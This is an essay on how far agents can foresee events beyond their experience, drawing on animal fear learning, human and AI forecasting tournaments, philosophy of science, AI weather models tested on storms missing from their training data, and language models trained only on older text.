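Some fears that look innate are partly learned. Michael Cook and Susan Mineka studied laboratory-raised rhesus monkeys that were not afraid of snakes. The monkeys became afraid after watching videos of other monkeys reacting to a snake with terror. When Cook and Mineka edited the videos so that the terrified monkey appeared to be reacting to flowers, the viewers did not learn to fear flowers. The monkeys apparently inherited a readiness to learn one fear rather than another, which works like a prior, but they still needed something like testimony to turn that readiness into fear.

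Inherited fear does not protect animals whose ancestors had nothing to fear. Marine iguanas on the Galápagos Islands lived for millions of years almost without predators on land, until people brought dogs and cats. Thomas Rödl and colleagues found in 2007 that iguanas that had never been hunted let a person walk up close, and that chasing them did not raise their stress hormones. After the researchers caught and harassed them, the iguanas' stress hormones rose and they fled somewhat earlier, but still not early enough to escape a dog.

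Animals do act on dangers that nothing in their own experience has shown them, so the narrow reading is false, at least if avoiding a coral snake on sight counts as anticipating a bite. The wide reading, which counts inherited information as experience, is consistent with all of these cases. It also has more content than it seemed to, because it implies that an inherited response should be missing where the ancestors never met the danger, and should fade in a lineage that stops meeting it. The iguanas fit the first prediction and the laboratory bacteria fit the second.

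Someone could defend the narrow reading by treating the lineage as the agent, so that the ancestors' encounters count as its own operational experience. But a lineage learns through the deaths of its members, which doesn't help an engineer building a single robot.

### How far ahead people can see

If experience means only what a person has lived through, people can foresee more than their experience allows, because they inherit instincts and can also read about wars, epidemics and elections they never lived through. It is harder to say whether they can foresee anything beyond what they have been told as well.

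The psychologist Philip Tetlock began measuring how well experts predict events in the 1980s. According to Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Tetlock was struck that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. He collected predictions from 284 experts over many years and published the results in 2005. On average, the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. Their accuracy fell toward chance for questions three to five years ahead.

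Forecasters did better between 2011 and 2015, when Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and others ran teams of volunteers in a forecasting tournament for the US intelligence agencies. Each year they picked the best few percent and called them superforecasters. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary participants looking 100 days ahead. So skilled people can forecast considerably further ahead, though their accuracy still falls as the date gets further away.

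How fast forecasting accuracy falls over time depends on the subject. In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues reported on forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, looking up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy fell faster on the questions where expertise gave no advantage.

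Long-range forecasts are vague partly because forecasters are too cautious. On a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents works as a forecast of 70 percent. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) compares such prices with results. In the last hour before the outcome is known, prices almost exactly match how often the events happen. More than a month ahead, they are too close to 50 cents. By the paper's estimate, a political contract that costs 70 cents a week before the result has about an 83 percent chance of paying out, so traders know somewhat more about the future than their prices suggest.

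Events without precedent are harder to foresee. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity and the trends behind them. By 2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance of happening by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6 percent.

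A single event that was given a 2.3 percent chance proves little, since such events should happen about once in 43 tries. But across this and three other measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of only 9.7 percent, compared with 24.6 percent for the experts. The four results are not independent, because one wrong belief about the speed of AI progress would make all four forecasts wrong. The forecasters also overestimated some technology, expecting machines to remove 32 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines did.

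Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Many of the questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that didn't occur, which such methods predict well.

### The dispute between Tetlock and Taleb

Nassim Taleb, the former options trader who wrote *The Black Swan* (2007), thinks tournament scores measure the wrong thing. Most tournament questions have yes-or-no answers, while the damage from an event usually depends on its size. Tetlock accepted much of this, and he and Taleb wrote a paper about the difference in 2013.

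Suppose two forecasters both give a 5 percent chance that an epidemic will kill more than 10,000 people next year. A tournament will always give them the same score. But they may disagree completely about how bad such an epidemic would be. If sizes above a threshold K follow a power law, so that the chance of exceeding x is (K/x)^α, then

average size, given that the threshold is passed = αK/(α − 1)

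With α = 2, the average epidemic above the threshold kills 20,000 people, so the expected toll is 5 percent of that, or 1,000. With α = 1.1, the average is 110,000 and the expected toll is 5,500. If α is 1 or less, the formula gives no finite average, and the expected toll depends on the largest epidemic that could occur. The yes-or-no question contains no information about α, which determines how much a government should spend on hospitals.

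Rare events also provide very little data. By the rule of three, it takes about 3,000 independent questions without a single "yes" to rule out a rate of one in a thousand, and wars and financial crises are not independent. It would therefore take a very long time to tell a forecaster who says "one in a thousand" from one who says "one in ten thousand".

Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo repeated the criticism more harshly in a 2022 paper. Tetlock, Yunzi Lu and Mellers replied that they had never claimed to measure the risk of extreme catastrophes. They had set out to help intelligence analysts make better judgments, which required questions that resolve quickly. In their view, the two programs are compatible: Tetlock tries to predict real events without too many false alarms, while Taleb accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a catastrophe. They added that Taleb also needs probabilities,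 because nobody can guard against every imaginable disaster, and choosing among them requires judging which are likelier. They conceded that it is unclear how much their methods improve judgments about rare, enormous events.

Taleb seems right about what the scores can show, since in the 2022 tournament the institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-run questions and their views about risks to humanity by 2100. *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts in which crowd forecasts generally matched the observed frequencies but were biased in some highly consequential areas. Good average accuracy can hide such bias. Tetlock's point about choosing among disasters still stands.

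### Theories that nobody had thought of

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford collected cases in which scientists failed to imagine an alternative theory. He argued that they have repeatedly accepted a theory because it beat every rival they could think of, when a later theory that nobody had yet conceived of would have fit their evidence about equally well and eventually replaced it.

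One of Stanford's main cases is Charles Darwin's account of heredity. In 1868, Darwin proposed that each part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and form the same part in the child. He assumed that a parent's nose helps cause the child's nose. His cousin Francis Galton suggested something like the alternative, that both noses grow from hereditary material that parent and child share, and neither causes the other. Stanford argues from their letters that Darwin, though imaginative, failed to understand this idea.

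August Weismann thought in terms of shared hereditary material, but he assumed that cells become muscle or nerve by receiving different portions of it. He did not consider that every cell might keep all of it and use different parts.

Stanford concludes that today's scientists are probably missing alternatives too. Grant and Quiggin recommended the same kind of reasoning to the roulette player. Michael Devitt replied in 2011 that the record of past failures is a poor guide, because scientific methods and instruments have improved so much. Stanford answered that modern science may be less adventurous than Victorian science, since peer review and large grants favor projects that look safe. It is hard to say who is right about the trend. Even if Devitt is, the problem is only smaller, because better methods for testing theories don't necessarily help anyone think of new ones.

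Darwin had evidence that fit a better theory and lacked only the idea, so he could have foreseen more from his experience than he did. More experience of the same kind may not help people in that position.

### Language models against the best forecasters

A language model that makes forecasts is almost the opposite of the agent that Helgason and colleagues proposed. It learned almost entirely from text that other people wrote, and its operational experience may consist of a few web searches. If the narrow reading were true, it should be very bad at forecasting.

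AI forecasting is now about as good as that of the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests AI systems on real events that haven't happened yet. In the institute's earlier report, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model had an average Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and answering 50 percent to everything scores 0.25. The institute projected from a linear trend that the best models would match superforecasters in late 2026.

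They met slightly earlier. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. It also ranked above the superforecasters on prediction-market questions, which more often require judgment about one-off events.

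Two problems limit what the ranking shows. The superforecasters last answered questions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how they would have done on newer ones. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has an interest in the outcome, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness. The second problem, raised in *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), is that entrants receive the current market price for market questions. Of the forecasters with enough resolved questions to test, 442 scored worse than that price, and none reliably beat it. A system can therefore do well on these questions mostly by repeating what traders already believe.

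In another contest, the forecasting platform Metaculus matches AI systems against a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by only 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The 2026 margin was far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual AI system.

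Leading human and AI forecasters are roughly equal in skill, and they share at least one weakness. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that both have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical questions with million-dollar prizes, before the end of the year, but it solved one within months.

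### Has anyone tested unprecedented events?

Skill at forecasting rare events is difficult to measure in the real world because each event happens only once. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *ForecastBench-Sim* by using simulated worlds. They ran a city-building game to a certain year, wrote a report on the state of the city, and asked 24 language models what would happen next. Then they continued the game 1,000 times from the same point with different random numbers, which gave them a good estimate of each event's true probability.

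On 940 questions about events with a true probability of 5 percent or less, the true average was 1.5 percent, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5 to 30 percent. More capable models overestimated less. Some of this error is unavoidable, because Lee and colleagues chose the questions by their true probabilities, which the models couldn't see. Suppose two cities look identical in the report, but a disaster has a 1 percent chance in the first and a 19 percent chance in the second. A sensible forecaster says 10 percent for both and will seem to overestimate the risk in the first city. Still, 8 of the 24 models did worse than a forecast based on how often similar events had happened in other cities.

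The models instead underestimated quantities that grow. In a strategy game, the outcome should have exceeded their figures at most 25 percent of the time, but it did so 56 percent of the time when they forecast 150 turns ahead. Lee and colleagues found the same bias with historical measles outbreaks in the United States, where case counts 20 weeks ahead exceeded the equivalent figures 82 percent of the time. A model can thus exaggerate the chance of a named disaster and also underestimate how large an outbreak will become. This supports Taleb's view that skill at yes-or-no questions is a poor guide to skill at judging size.

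All of these rare events were of a known kind. Fires and plane crashes are part of the game, and each question named its event. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) comes closer to unprecedented events, with about 20 questions in areas where comparable events are rare or absent. One is whether experiments will confirm a fifth fundamental force by 2035. None of the questions resolves before 2027, so nobody can score the answers yet.

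Even these questions can't test whether a forecaster would have thought of the event unaided, because the question itself describes the event. Anyone who reads "Will physicists find a fifth force?" then has the idea of a fifth force. Such a tournament can test forecasts of unprecedented events, such as the first gold medal for an AI, but not of kinds of events unknown to the participants. To test those, researchers would have to ask forecasters to describe in their own words what will happen, seal the answers, and compare them with events years later. None of the results here comes from such a test.

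### Can organisms do something that algorithms cannot?

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* that organisms constantly find possibilities that nobody could have listed in advance, and that no algorithm can do this. They therefore reject the idea that machines and living things share a limit.

They argue that general intelligence requires finding new affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's word for what surroundings offer an agent, good or bad. A step lets an agent climb, and a locked door prevents it from entering. A car's engine block can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight, a rack for wine bottles or a tool for cracking coconuts. Nobody can complete this list, because the uses depend on the goals and abilities of whoever has the engine block, and those keep changing. Nor can anyone deduce one use from another, since being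 a good paperweight doesn't imply being good at cracking coconuts.

They argue that an algorithm works with a fixed stock of basic objects, properties and operations, which they call its ontology. It can combine these in a vast number of ways, as a child can with Lego bricks, but it cannot add anything that was not at least implicit in them from the start. A person with scissors and sticky tape, however, can cut up the bricks and join them in ways the manufacturer never provided for. They reason that if the uses of things cannot be listed beforehand, no fixed ontology covers every use, so algorithms must miss some uses that organisms find. They conclude that organisms are not Turing machines, meaning that no computer program could reproduce everything an organism does.

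"How Organisms Come to Know the World" considers whether a robot could find new uses for objects by exploring. A robot trying to open a coconut might bump into an engine block and discover that it is hard and has sharp corners. But the paper questions how the robot would know that hardness matters and that moving the block to the left does not. Opening the coconut may take several steps, and the robot gets no sign of progress until the last one, so it depends on luck. Organisms manage, according to the paper, because things matter to them. A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself to stay alive, and this gives it goals of its own, while a robot's goals come from its designers.

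The description of the problem is good, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Even if nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, a program may still be able to find a particular use when it needs one. Nobody can list all the sentences of English either, yet a short program can generate any of them, given time. Whether a new use falls outside an ontology also depends on the level of description, just as "the ball lands in some pocket" covers 00. A robot with no symbol for "coconut cracker" may still be able to represent the shapes, forces and motions that make up cracking a coconut. Roli and colleagues answer that such a use was implicit in the ontology and so is not truly new. By that standard, a crow's discoveries may not be new either, since they may be implicit in what its inherited senses and nerves can represent.

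In *Hierarchical Affordance Discovery using Intrinsic Motivation* (2020), which predates Roli and colleagues' paper, a robot explored its surroundings and in most runs found about 12 affordances. The researchers had expected three: moving itself, pushing an object, and pushing one object with another. The rest were correlations they had not intended but judged valid. The designers chose the variables and the learning method, which Roli and colleagues could raise as an objection, but evolution supplied the equivalents for animals.

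In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport criticizes a related argument from a book by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith. He objects that the book shows at most that artificial general intelligence is impossible in practice with current mathematical techniques, not that it is logically impossible. The same objection seems to apply to the robot and the coconut. A blind search with no sign of progress may take hopelessly long without being logically impossible, and a better prior about which properties tend to be useful would shorten it.

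*Informational Resilience in the Human Cognitive Ecology* shares Kauffman and Roli's starting point but objects that they treat information as something with meaningful content. It says this may conflict with the theory of living things as self-making systems, on which their 2022 argument relies.

Roli and colleagues described mathematical discovery as a series of insights that no algorithm captures, and cited Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. AI systems now solve important open problems in mathematics, which weakens this example. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) cites this progress as a reason he changed his mind about whether language models could compete with skilled forecasters. If the AI results don't count because people set the problems and a proof only combines permitted steps, then Wiles's proof can't be an example of something beyond algorithms either,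 since the same is true of it.

Roli and colleagues themselves raise the objection that observers may be unable to tell a real agent from a sophisticated imitation. They reply that their account explains more about living things, including how organisms repair themselves. That may be a good reason to prefer it as biology, but the reply includes no example of a task that a crow can do and a computer cannot.

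### Is improvising a kind of foresight?

Even if Roli and colleagues are right that organisms can find uses that no algorithm could, it wouldn't follow that organisms foresee more. In their example, someone repairs a leaking ceiling by wrapping a cork in a wax-soaked rag, stuffing it into the hole and fixing it with duct tape. This person may not have foreseen the leak, and had probably never thought of using a cork to patch a ceiling.

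The repair involves some anticipation, since the person expects the cork to hold before pushing it in. *Naturalizing relevance realization*, a later version of the argument, holds more generally that any organism pursuing a goal has to anticipate the consequences of its actions. But the person predicts how the repair will go after the water has started coming through, and the prediction depends on familiar facts, such as that wax keeps out water and that tape sticks.

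Improvising is therefore a way to respond to an event nobody anticipated, and it works only if the event leaves enough time, as a leak usually does and a collapsing ceiling does not. The repair also required a cork, some wax and a roll of tape, which were already in the house, although nobody had bought them to mend a ceiling.

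## How far can theories and trained models reach beyond what has been observed?

People apply scientific theories to new cases, much as the person who stopped the leak with a cork applied familiar facts. For example, an engineer can calculate that a bridge will carry its load before anyone has built one like it.

Helgason and colleagues limited their 2013 concession to events that cannot be "rationally predicted in some way" from experience, so its scope depends on what counts as predictable. An agent can foresee rather little if only events similar to past ones count, but it may foresee things nobody has ever seen if events that follow from a theory supported by experience count too.

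### Guessing first and testing afterward

Karl Popper argued that people guess theories rather than derive them from observations. In his view, scientists then try hard to refute a theory and keep it only as long as it survives. He agreed with Hume that past cases can't justify a prediction, but thought science didn't need that kind of justification.

The physicist David Deutsch defends a version of this view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), and adds that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that nobody can change its details without spoiling its account of the facts. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. The myth would account for winter just as well with another goddess or another cause of grief. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere gets weaker sunlight for part of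 the year. This explanation is much harder to vary, since a different tilt would produce different seasons. It also implies that Australia has summer while Greece has winter, which someone who had never left Athens could have worked out.

Deutsch's criterion suggests an answer to Goodman's puzzle too. The "grue" hypothesis is easy to vary, because its date could as well be 2101 as 2100. But someone who grew up speaking of "grue" and "bleen" could make the same objection to "green". Preferring explanations that are hard to vary therefore works like a prior, probably a good one, that a person has to bring to the evidence.

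### A prediction that its author rejected

General relativity, Albert Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity, is a well-documented example of a theory that applied to cases nobody had observed. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) lists what Einstein started from: experiments indicating that the speed of light is constant, James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, the principle that free fall locally cancels the effects of gravity, and a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't explain.

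None of these was an observation of gravity bending light. But the theory implies that a ray passing a mass M at distance R bends by an angle

θ = 4GM/(c²R)

where G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. Physicists already had values for everything on the right-hand side. For a ray that just misses the Sun, the angle comes to 1.75 arcseconds, or one two-thousandth of a degree. *The Coherence Principle* (2026) notes that this is twice what Newton's theory gives if light consists of particles, and that observations during a solar eclipse confirmed it in 1919.

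*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) recounts that when Einstein applied the equations to the whole universe in 1917, he found that they didn't allow a universe full of matter to stay the same size, so he added a term that did. In 1929, the astronomer Edwin Hubble showed that the light of distant galaxies is stretched in proportion to their distance, as it would be if the universe were expanding. The paper says the unmodified equations had predicted exactly this. That slightly overstates the prediction, because the equations ruled out the unchanging universe Einstein believed in but allowed either expansion or contraction.

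An expanding universe was arguably of an unknown kind for astronomers before general relativity, because they had no way to represent space itself stretching. The theory provided one before anyone had observed the expansion. But Einstein didn't anticipate it, because he trusted his equations less than his belief in a static universe. In the terms of Helgason's design, a predictor had produced the right future state, but the agent gave it too little weight.

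### Did experience select the theory?

An inductivist, someone who thinks that knowledge of new cases comes from old ones, can reply that physicists used experience to select general relativity. They took it seriously because it fitted Mercury's orbit and everything Newton's theory had already explained, and they would have doubted it if the 1919 measurements had contradicted its predictions.

*The Coherence Principle* offers some support for this by asking how general relativity would have fared under a prior that favors theories consistent with well-tested physics. Someone who based that prior on the physics of 1900 would have thought the theory very unlikely, but someone who based it on special relativity, the theory of space and time that Einstein published only five years later, would have favored it. The paper makes clear that this is a reconstruction and that Einstein wasn't calculating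 with priors.

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind takes a position closer to Popper's. He cites a letter in which Einstein described discovery as an intuitive jump from experience to axioms, followed by logical deduction. Zahavy argues that finding patterns in data cannot account for general relativity because there was so little data. He also argues that language models lack any mechanism for such jumps. The second argument now looks weaker than the first, because AI systems have solved open problems in mathematics since January 2026. But a proof doesn't need to match observations, so this is only indirect evidence about physics.

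Popper and Deutsch are partly answering a different question from the inductivist. They explain where theories come from, while the inductivist is concerned with why anyone should rely on one theory more than another. The second question matters more for anticipation, since an agent has little reason to act on an untested guess.

Scientists can't tell from a well-tested theory alone where it will stop working. In 1846, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's theory to attribute irregularities in Uranus's orbit to an unseen planet, and observers found Neptune very close to where he had predicted. In 1859, he likewise attributed the drift in Mercury's orbit to unseen matter near the Sun. Astronomers searched for decades for the supposed planet, which they called Vulcan, but it doesn't exist. Le Verrier had used the same theory and much the same method both times, so his first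 success was a good reason to trust the second prediction.

### How much could a perfect reasoner infer from a few pictures?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, thinks people greatly underestimate what a good enough reasoner could do with a small amount of data. In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), humans have an average IQ of 140, and one day stars begin to brighten or dim, one per second. The changes spell out a message of 4,194,304 binary digits, and a second message of the same kind begins ten years later.

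After years of work on the first message, two theories remain. One treats it as a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other as a grid of cells that change by fixed rules. The second message fits the five-dimensional theory and none of the leading versions of the grid theory. The third contains information about acceleration and requires a big revision, and the fifth looks almost exactly as physicists expected. The physicists have discovered much of the physics of another universe from a handful of images. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently, and that an ideal reasoner with a camera would be considering general relativity after three pictures of an apple dropping.

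The story takes its theoretical limit from Solomonoff induction, in which each binary digit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining hypotheses, counted by weight. A law of physics that took 10,000 bits to write down would start with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, so 10,000 perfectly informative digits could in principle single it out. One message contains over 400 times as many digits. But Yudkowsky also grants that a digit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with.

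That condition is the main problem for the apple, according to the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal. The pictures would show the apple speeding up, but so would pictures from inside an accelerating rocket, or from a world where the ground simply pulls on everything. The pull between two apples is far too weak for a camera to pick up. Henry Cavendish needed special equipment to measure such a force in the laboratory in the 1790s.

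Under Newton's law, gravity weakens with the square of the distance from the Earth's center, which is about 6,370 km below the surface. Over a fall of one meter, it changes by about one part in three million. If it weakened with the cube of the distance, it would change by about one part in two million. Pictures that divide the meter into 1,000 pixels can't distinguish either law from a constant pull, so the reasoner would have to choose among the three using its prior.

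Yudkowsky claimed only that the reasoner would be considering general relativity, and titotal acknowledges that one can read the passage this way. That weaker claim may well be right, since general relativity is fairly short and a reasoner that works through short theories will reach it before long. But the reasoner will also reach a huge number of wrong theories, and it won't be able to tell from the pictures which to believe. Titotal seems right that such a reasoner couldn't use the theory to predict much. It would still have gained something, because it could now represent the bending of light and look for it.

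The physicists in the story also already know calculus and the geometry of projections, which their ancestors developed while studying a different universe. Their success is better evidence that inherited mathematics is useful than that anyone could infer as much from the pictures alone.

### Training a weather model without the strongest storms

Researchers can test how far a real system goes beyond its record by deleting part of the record. Weather is a good subject for this test, and the events of interest are called "gray swans." According to *Assessing Catastrophes*, Ning Lin and Kerry Emanuel introduced the term in 2015 for severe storms that nobody would predict from history alone but that may be foreseeable when history is combined with physical knowledge.

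In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state. They trained five copies of the network on each of five datasets drawn from the weather of 1979 to 2015, and tested all 25 on 20 Category 5 cyclones, the strongest class, from 2018 to 2023. They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its center, which is lower in stronger storms. In their data, Category 5 covers storms below about 970 hectopascals (hPa).

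| What they removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter of the data, but no strong storms | About equally good |
| All samples with Category 3–5 storms, also about a quarter | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Strong storms in the Western Pacific only | Many storms there still reached Category 5 |
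| Strong storms in the North Atlantic only | Some skill there, well above the version with no strong storms |

The random deletion controls for the amount of data. The third version had just as much data as the second, so its failure was due to which data it lacked.

The version trained without strong storms also made dangerous errors. Hurricane Lee strengthened very quickly in September 2023, and the versions trained on strong storms forecast this about a day late. Every forecast from the version trained without them showed Lee weakening at first and then slowly recovering, ending as a moderate Category 3 storm. When Sun and colleagues started that version from a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken toward the range it had been trained on. Nothing in its output indicated a problem, and a user who checked the usual scores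 would not have found one either, because its scores for global weather, storm paths and weaker cyclones were about as good as those of the full version.

The remaining training data still included plenty of storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these didn't help. Sun and colleagues think this is because tropical cyclones get their energy from the heat that water vapor releases as it condenses, while storms outside the tropics depend on contrasts between warm and cold air. Strong tropical cyclones from a different ocean did help. On 3 of the 13 test storms in the Western Pacific, the version trained without strong tropical cyclones from that region did about as well as the version trained on all the data.

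The experiment covers one type of weather and one network, which is older and takes less compute to train than the leading ones. Sun and colleagues expect similar networks to have the same weakness, but they present this as speculation.

### A record rainfall in Dubai

A later study, *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026), extends the result about oceans to the rain that surprised people in Dubai in April 2024. About 60 mm fell around the city in 12 hours, nearly double the 33 mm maximum for that area in the training data of several AI weather models. Two of these models, GraphCast and AIFS, still forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead.

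A model could forecast a storm stronger than any it has seen in a region in two ways. It could extrapolate from the weaker storms it has seen there, or it could apply what it has learned from equally strong storms of the same type elsewhere, which is called translocation. To find out which GraphCast had done for Dubai, researchers trained it further on altered data in which no similar storm outside the Dubai area produced more than 30 mm of rain. Its new forecast for Dubai was only slightly above 30 mm, although it still got the winds and pressure right.

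This is good evidence of translocation, since changing the data for other places changed the forecast for Dubai. It is weaker evidence against extrapolation, because the altered data lacked heavy storms and also contained false examples in which ideal conditions for a downpour produced only modest rain. A model that could otherwise have extrapolated might have learned from these examples to predict modest rain in such conditions. The cyclone experiment is a cleaner test of extrapolation because it deleted strong storms without falsifying any.

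A model can also forecast a storm badly when its training data includes a heavier one. The five heaviest storms of this type in the test period produced 90 to 100 mm, and GraphCast's training data included one of 126 mm, but its forecasts peaked at between 30 and 60 mm. Sun and colleagues attribute part of this shortfall to smoothing, which occurs because neural networks learn large features more readily than small ones such as intense rain.

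### Do newer weather models do better?

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models, which produce many possible futures instead of one, on 178 cyclones. The best of them, FGN, predicted storm paths better than the leading physics-based system for about 90 percent of the 41 storms compared from 2025. FGN and another new model still made the peak winds too weak, and the physics-based system came closer. Both did reproduce how wind and pressure vary together, once Chalumeau and colleagues had corrected for the models' overall bias. FourCastNet had failed a related check in the earlier experiment, where even the version trained on everything got the balance between wind and pressure wrong near the storm's center.

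AI models can avoid underestimating peak winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which was trained on a database of cyclones as well as general weather data. It has run live since June 2025 and predicts storm strength better than specialized regional models. But its developers achieved this by adding cyclone records to the training data, and neither of these newer evaluations removed strong storms from the training data to test the effect.

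Physics-based models start with an advantage here because their equations for the motion of air apply to storms of any strength. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison by Zhongwei Zhang and others in which physics-based models outperformed AI models on record-breaking weather. Deutsch would expect roughly this result, since the equations explain how air moves and aren't limited to the storms on record.

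Researchers can also invent storms that never happened. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started with Hurricane Fiona, which went north over the Atlantic in 2022. They used a weather model to search for small changes to the starting conditions that would make it turn west. The altered storm followed a path like Hurricane Sandy's, which hit the US East Coast in 2012, and its central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Planners could use such storms to test flood defenses, and developers could add them to training data. If the weather model is wrong about extremes, the invented storms will be wrong in the same way.

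### Language models that stop at 1930

Researchers can also cut off a language model's record at a date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model on 260 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of English text from before 1931. They then gave it short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events and measured how surprising it found them. If a model gives a text of B bytes the probability p, its surprise is

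−log₂(p)/B

bits per byte. Small differences add up, since an extra 0.1 bits per byte over a 100-byte description makes the whole description about a thousand times less probable. Talkie's surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off.

This curve seems to measure how much text about a period the model was trained on at least as much as it measures foresight. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), on a model of classical Chinese, reports a similar test using chronicles of the years before and after 1840. For models of older text, surprise was higher on the later years whether or not their training text stopped at 1840, and one of these models had trained on a collection that included the chronicle itself. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested several historical models on 2,344 events. Surprise began to rise around each model's cut-off, in some cases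 shortly before it, perhaps because few books had yet been written about the last years before the cut-off.

Even a larger language model may do worse on text written after its training period. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which surveys research on this problem, cites a 2021 finding that models get worse on such text and that size alone doesn't fix it.

The cut-offs are also imperfect. Later material slipped into Talkie's training text, so it correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and can give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. Even so, The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the model called a second world war unlikely and described 2026 as a world of steamships and railroads. Many people in 1930 would have said the same. A fair test of its foresight would compare its probabilities for specific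 events with forecasts that people made at the time.

Levine and colleagues also gave their historical models programming problems in Python, a language from the 1990s, with a few working programs as examples. The models solved some very simple problems within 100 attempts each. In the best case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The change was small, but computer programming didn't exist as a subject in 1930. The examples in the prompt made the solution possible, so the model was learning quickly from new information rather than foreseeing it.

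### Could a model from 1911 find general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a much harder test. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train an AI system only on knowledge from before 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. He would count success as a sign of artificial general intelligence. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) mentions a recent attempt called Machina Mirabilis. It also suggests testing AI systems in artificial worlds with hidden laws, where the answer could not have leaked into their training data.

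The 1911 cut-off makes the test fairer than it may sound. By then, physicists had special relativity and knew about the drift in Mercury's orbit, and Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration have equivalent effects. That same year he predicted that the Sun would bend starlight, though by only half the right amount. A system that passed would have drawn a very difficult conclusion from a nearly sufficient record. With a cut-off of 1850, most of the relevant observations would be missing, and by the reasoning in *The Coherence Principle*, a sensible system should bet against general relativity.

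### What must a general agent know?

A theorem from Google DeepMind approaches the question from the opposite direction, by asking what an agent must already know if it can handle many tasks. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that pursues goals with up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another. Its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so a small δ means a very capable agent. Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. They proved that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can work out P with an error of at most

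√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals that it can't achieve together. Its choice shows which goal it is more likely to achieve, and an observer can estimate the probability by adjusting the goals until the choice switches. Learning to act this well therefore takes as much information as learning an accurate model of the environment. However, Richens and colleagues proved that agents that care only about the next step need no such model.

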